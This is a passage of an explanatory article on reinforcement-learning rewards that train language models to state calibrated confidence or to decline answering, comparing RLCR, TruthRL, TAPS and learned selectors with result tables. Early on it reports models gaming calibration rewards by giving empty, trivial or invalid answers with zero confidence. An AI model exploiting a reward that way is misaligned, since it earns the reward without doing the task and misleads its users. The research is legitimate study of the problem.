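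Some other rewards for calibration lack this property. If the squared gap were the only penalty, a model could avoid it by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero.

A logarithmic penalty, another standard measure of calibration, can also reward wrong answers, even with the extra point for being right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would lose about 0.31 points on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would lose nothing. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with this penalty almost always gave an invalid answer. A model trained with it on real questions did not do this, though it did slightly worse than one trained with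 RLCR.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, objects that RLCR's lowest reward for a right answer equals its highest reward for a wrong one, since both are zero when the model states 0% confidence. This could matter on the hardest questions, where the model has little incentive to improve. By the p² formula, raising the chance of being right from 1% to 5% adds only 0.0024 to RLCR's average reward, compared with 0.04 for a right-or-wrong reward. Giving 2 points for a right answer instead of 1 would make any right answer earn more than any wrong one. Stating accurate confidence would still earn the highest average reward, which would be p + p².

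### Results in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs of background. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, listed ways it could be wrong and stated its confidence.

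The table gives results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and averages over six other sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
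| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with RLCR was about as accurate as the one trained with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and far better calibrated. The ordinary model stated almost complete certainty about everything, so its calibration error was about the same as its error rate. But it hadn't been trained to state its confidence, and the researchers had to add a sentence asking for it.

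The classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right, is a fairer comparison for RLCR. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and did worse on the other datasets. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the classifier both had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics, against 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward alone. But the classifier was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

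Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from the reward rather than from listing doubts. RLCR's calibration error was only 0.09 even without the list, and asking the right-or-wrong model to write one reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

One test question was about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer was Annick Bricaud. The right-or-wrong model gave Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence. The RLCR model gave "Dr. David W. Schiedek", described him as not well known in the field, and put its confidence at 25%. It still made up an answer, but any cut-off above 25% would have replaced it with "I don't know".

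### One model for a quiz and a clinic

A quiz with no penalty for errors can show every answer, while a clinic where an error loses 9 points should show only answers with confidence above 90%. Both can use the same model because changing the cut-off requires no retraining.

RLCR in effect trains for every threshold at once. Suppose that at threshold t a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and declining earns zero. This is the usual scoring with every score multiplied by 1 − t, so it leads to the same decisions. A model that states q has its answer released at every threshold below q. Twice its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

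$$2\int_0^q (z - t)\,dt = 2qz - q^2 = z - (q-z)^2 ,$$

which is RLCR's reward.

TruthRL's reward for declining gives much less control over how often a model answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different values of this reward. When declining scored the same as an error (−1), the models answered nearly every question. At −0.9 they answered far fewer, and raising the reward from there to zero changed little.

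Damani and colleagues also trained a model that earned 1 point for a right answer, half a point for declining and nothing for an error. They then told it never to decline and asked for its confidence. On HotpotQA its calibration error was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.61, both worse than RLCR's. They explain that such a reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. The comparison gives RLCR an advantage, though, because the other model was never trained to state its confidence.

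### Training a model to decline or selecting its answers

An operator can also get the confidence from a separate component that scores a finished answer. Terven and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-14B, to compare this method with prompting and reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. They tested thresholds (t) of 65% and 85% on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from Natural Questions.

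The prompt included a threshold and an instruction to answer only if the model's chance of being right was above it. The reinforcement learning experiments covered four variants, each trained three times, on thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. The variants differed in whether training compared four or eight replies at a time, whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three, and whether the reward followed the threshold in the prompt or stayed at 75%.

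For selection, the model was left unchanged and gave its best answer to every question. With a basic filter, the same model then judged whether each answer was true or false, and its preference was converted into a probability using 500 other TriviaQA questions. A learned selector did the same after fine-tuning on 8,000 of the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong.

The table averages the two thresholds. "Wrong" is the share of the given answers that were wrong, and the score is per 100 questions.

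| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong | Score | Natural Questions: answered | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Basic filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
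| Decline everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model decline to answer far more often, but none of the changes between variants helped consistently. For example, making the reward follow the requested threshold changed the TriviaQA score by +5.1, +7.5 and −1.9 points in the three runs. The best variant also didn't adapt much to the threshold in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only about 2 percentage points.

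One reason may be that when a group contains no abstention, a higher t lowers every reward in the group equally, so the model learns nothing about the penalty from it.

On TriviaQA, at the 65% threshold, the selector and the basic filter each released about 40% of the answers, but 16% of the selector's released answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the filter's. At 85%, the basic filter released only 2 of the 2,000 answers, while the selector released 21%, and 89% of those were right. Refitting the basic filter's conversion with the same 8,000 labels didn't help, so the selector must have learned to judge the answers better.

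Training the three selectors took 1.9 hours, while the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours. Those runs used only 504 questions and the selector used 2,000, so the result doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could succeed with more training.

On Natural Questions, the selector missed both thresholds. Of the answers it released, 46% were wrong at the 65% threshold and a third were wrong at the 85% threshold. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 against the basic filter's 0.648. The problem was probably the conversion into probabilities, which the researchers had fitted on TriviaQA. Strict grading also contributed. In a review of 150 responses from both datasets, 40 that automatic matching had marked wrong were right. With those labels corrected, the selector's score on Natural Questions rose to −0.4, too close to zero to tell whether it was worse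 than declining every question.

### Training for accuracy, then filtering

Training a model to decline also changes how well it answers, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated the two effects. Let r₀ be the share of questions the original model gets wrong and c the share the trained model answers. The error rate among the trained model's answers is

$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}} .$$

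G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, including 24 it previously got wrong, and answers the other 70. Training also corrects a net 4 of those 70 answers. That leaves 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 errors among 70 answers, or 17%.

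TruthRL's advantage over a good filter on the untrained model came from G_ans, which averaged 5 percentage points. The researchers therefore trained the model only for accuracy, with a right-or-wrong reward, and added a filter afterward. They call this TAPS, for "train for accuracy, then post-hoc select". Their best filter was a small classifier that uses the model's internal state at the end of its answer. It is simpler than the circuit-based classifier that Nguyen and colleagues built.

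They tested three models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average share of wrong answers when all the methods in a row answer the same number of questions. UCPO is a later reinforcement learning method that adjusts the incentive to decline questions as training proceeds.

| Method trained to decline | Its error rate | Filter on the untrained model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
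| TruthRL, reward of −0.5 for declining | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| TruthRL, reward of 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, reward of 0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS has only a small lead over TruthRL, and did better in just 17 of 27 comparisons. On Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, TAPS's error rate was 5 points lower on average, but on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher. TAPS roughly matches TruthRL and leaves the cut-off adjustable. A developer could add a filter to a TruthRL model, but the filter could only withhold more answers, since the model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

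Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less informative, much as preference training can damage calibration. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, agreement between repeated answers became less reliable as a sign of correctness on two of the three sets. The classifier stayed more reliable because the researchers refitted it after the training.

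They trained and tested within each set of questions, and chose each cut-off to match the number of questions the rival method answered. Their results therefore show how well a filter ranks answers, but not whether answers above a 90% cut-off would be right 90% of the time, which is what the clinic needs to know. Terven and colleagues set their thresholds in advance, which is a harder test. Their selector met both thresholds on TriviaQA but neither on Natural Questions.

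### When confidence doesn't follow accuracy

RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21 outside HotpotQA, but that average combines errors in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, the model was right 12% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time, with an error of 0.30. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average stated confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second. Its confidence would then have differed by only 15 points between the two sets, while its accuracy differed by 79, so a cut-off that suits one set would be badly wrong for the other.

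*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B in mathematics. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Training reduced the calibration error without making the model any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

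They trace this to what models do before the training. Three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and mostly used a few high values even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the values that a model states. If π_i is the probability of stating value i, u_i its average reward and J the average reward over all values, the pressure on that value is

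$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Training therefore barely pushes a model towards 30% if the model gives that figure in only one reply in a hundred, even where 30% would be accurate. Granite had the same problem with "I don't know", which almost never appeared in its replies before its training.

The main RLCR model used the full range of confidence values. But when Damani and colleagues applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the right-or-wrong reward, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The method's success seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

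Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and assign each reply a confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that reply's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30% of the replies are right, the right ones get 65% and the wrong ones 15%, so the average is still 30%. They use equal numbers of examples at each confidence value, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in replies that were right. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, the extra round reduced calibration error and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed similar.

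An operator can detect some overconfidence without knowing the right answers, by asking the model the same question several times and adding up its average confidence in each distinct answer. A person has only one birthday, so the total for a birthday question should not exceed 100%. The total for the three dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would exceed 100% if their average confidence were above a third. Damani and colleagues found totals close to 100% on HotpotQA but above it on unfamiliar datasets.

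### One number for a long answer

All these experiments used answers that a grader could mark right or wrong as a whole, but a single confidence score works poorly for a long answer. Suppose a summary contains nine claims that are each 99% likely to be true and one that is 50% likely, and that errors are independent. The chance that all ten are true is about 46%, so a clinic with a 90% cut-off would withhold the whole summary. If each claim had its own score, the clinic could delete the doubtful one, and the other nine would all be true about 91% of the time. But using RLCR's reward to train a model to score each claim would require checking every claim separately, which is much harder than comparing a short answer with a known one.

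### Showing a low confidence or withholding the answer

An operator could show a doubtful answer with the model's confidence score instead of withholding it. That protects users only if they act on the score, and none of these experiments included users. The closest evidence is the small test by Zhou and colleagues, in which people usually looked up the answer when a reply was hedged. But those hedges were in words, and a percentage attached to a fluent answer may be easier to ignore.

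Withholding the answer avoids this problem, but the operator has to choose the cut-off. Raters tend to prefer plain answers to hedged ones, so a company running a general chatbot may have a commercial reason to set the cut-off low. At a cut-off of zero, users would see every guess, including the invented winner of the Jerlov Award.
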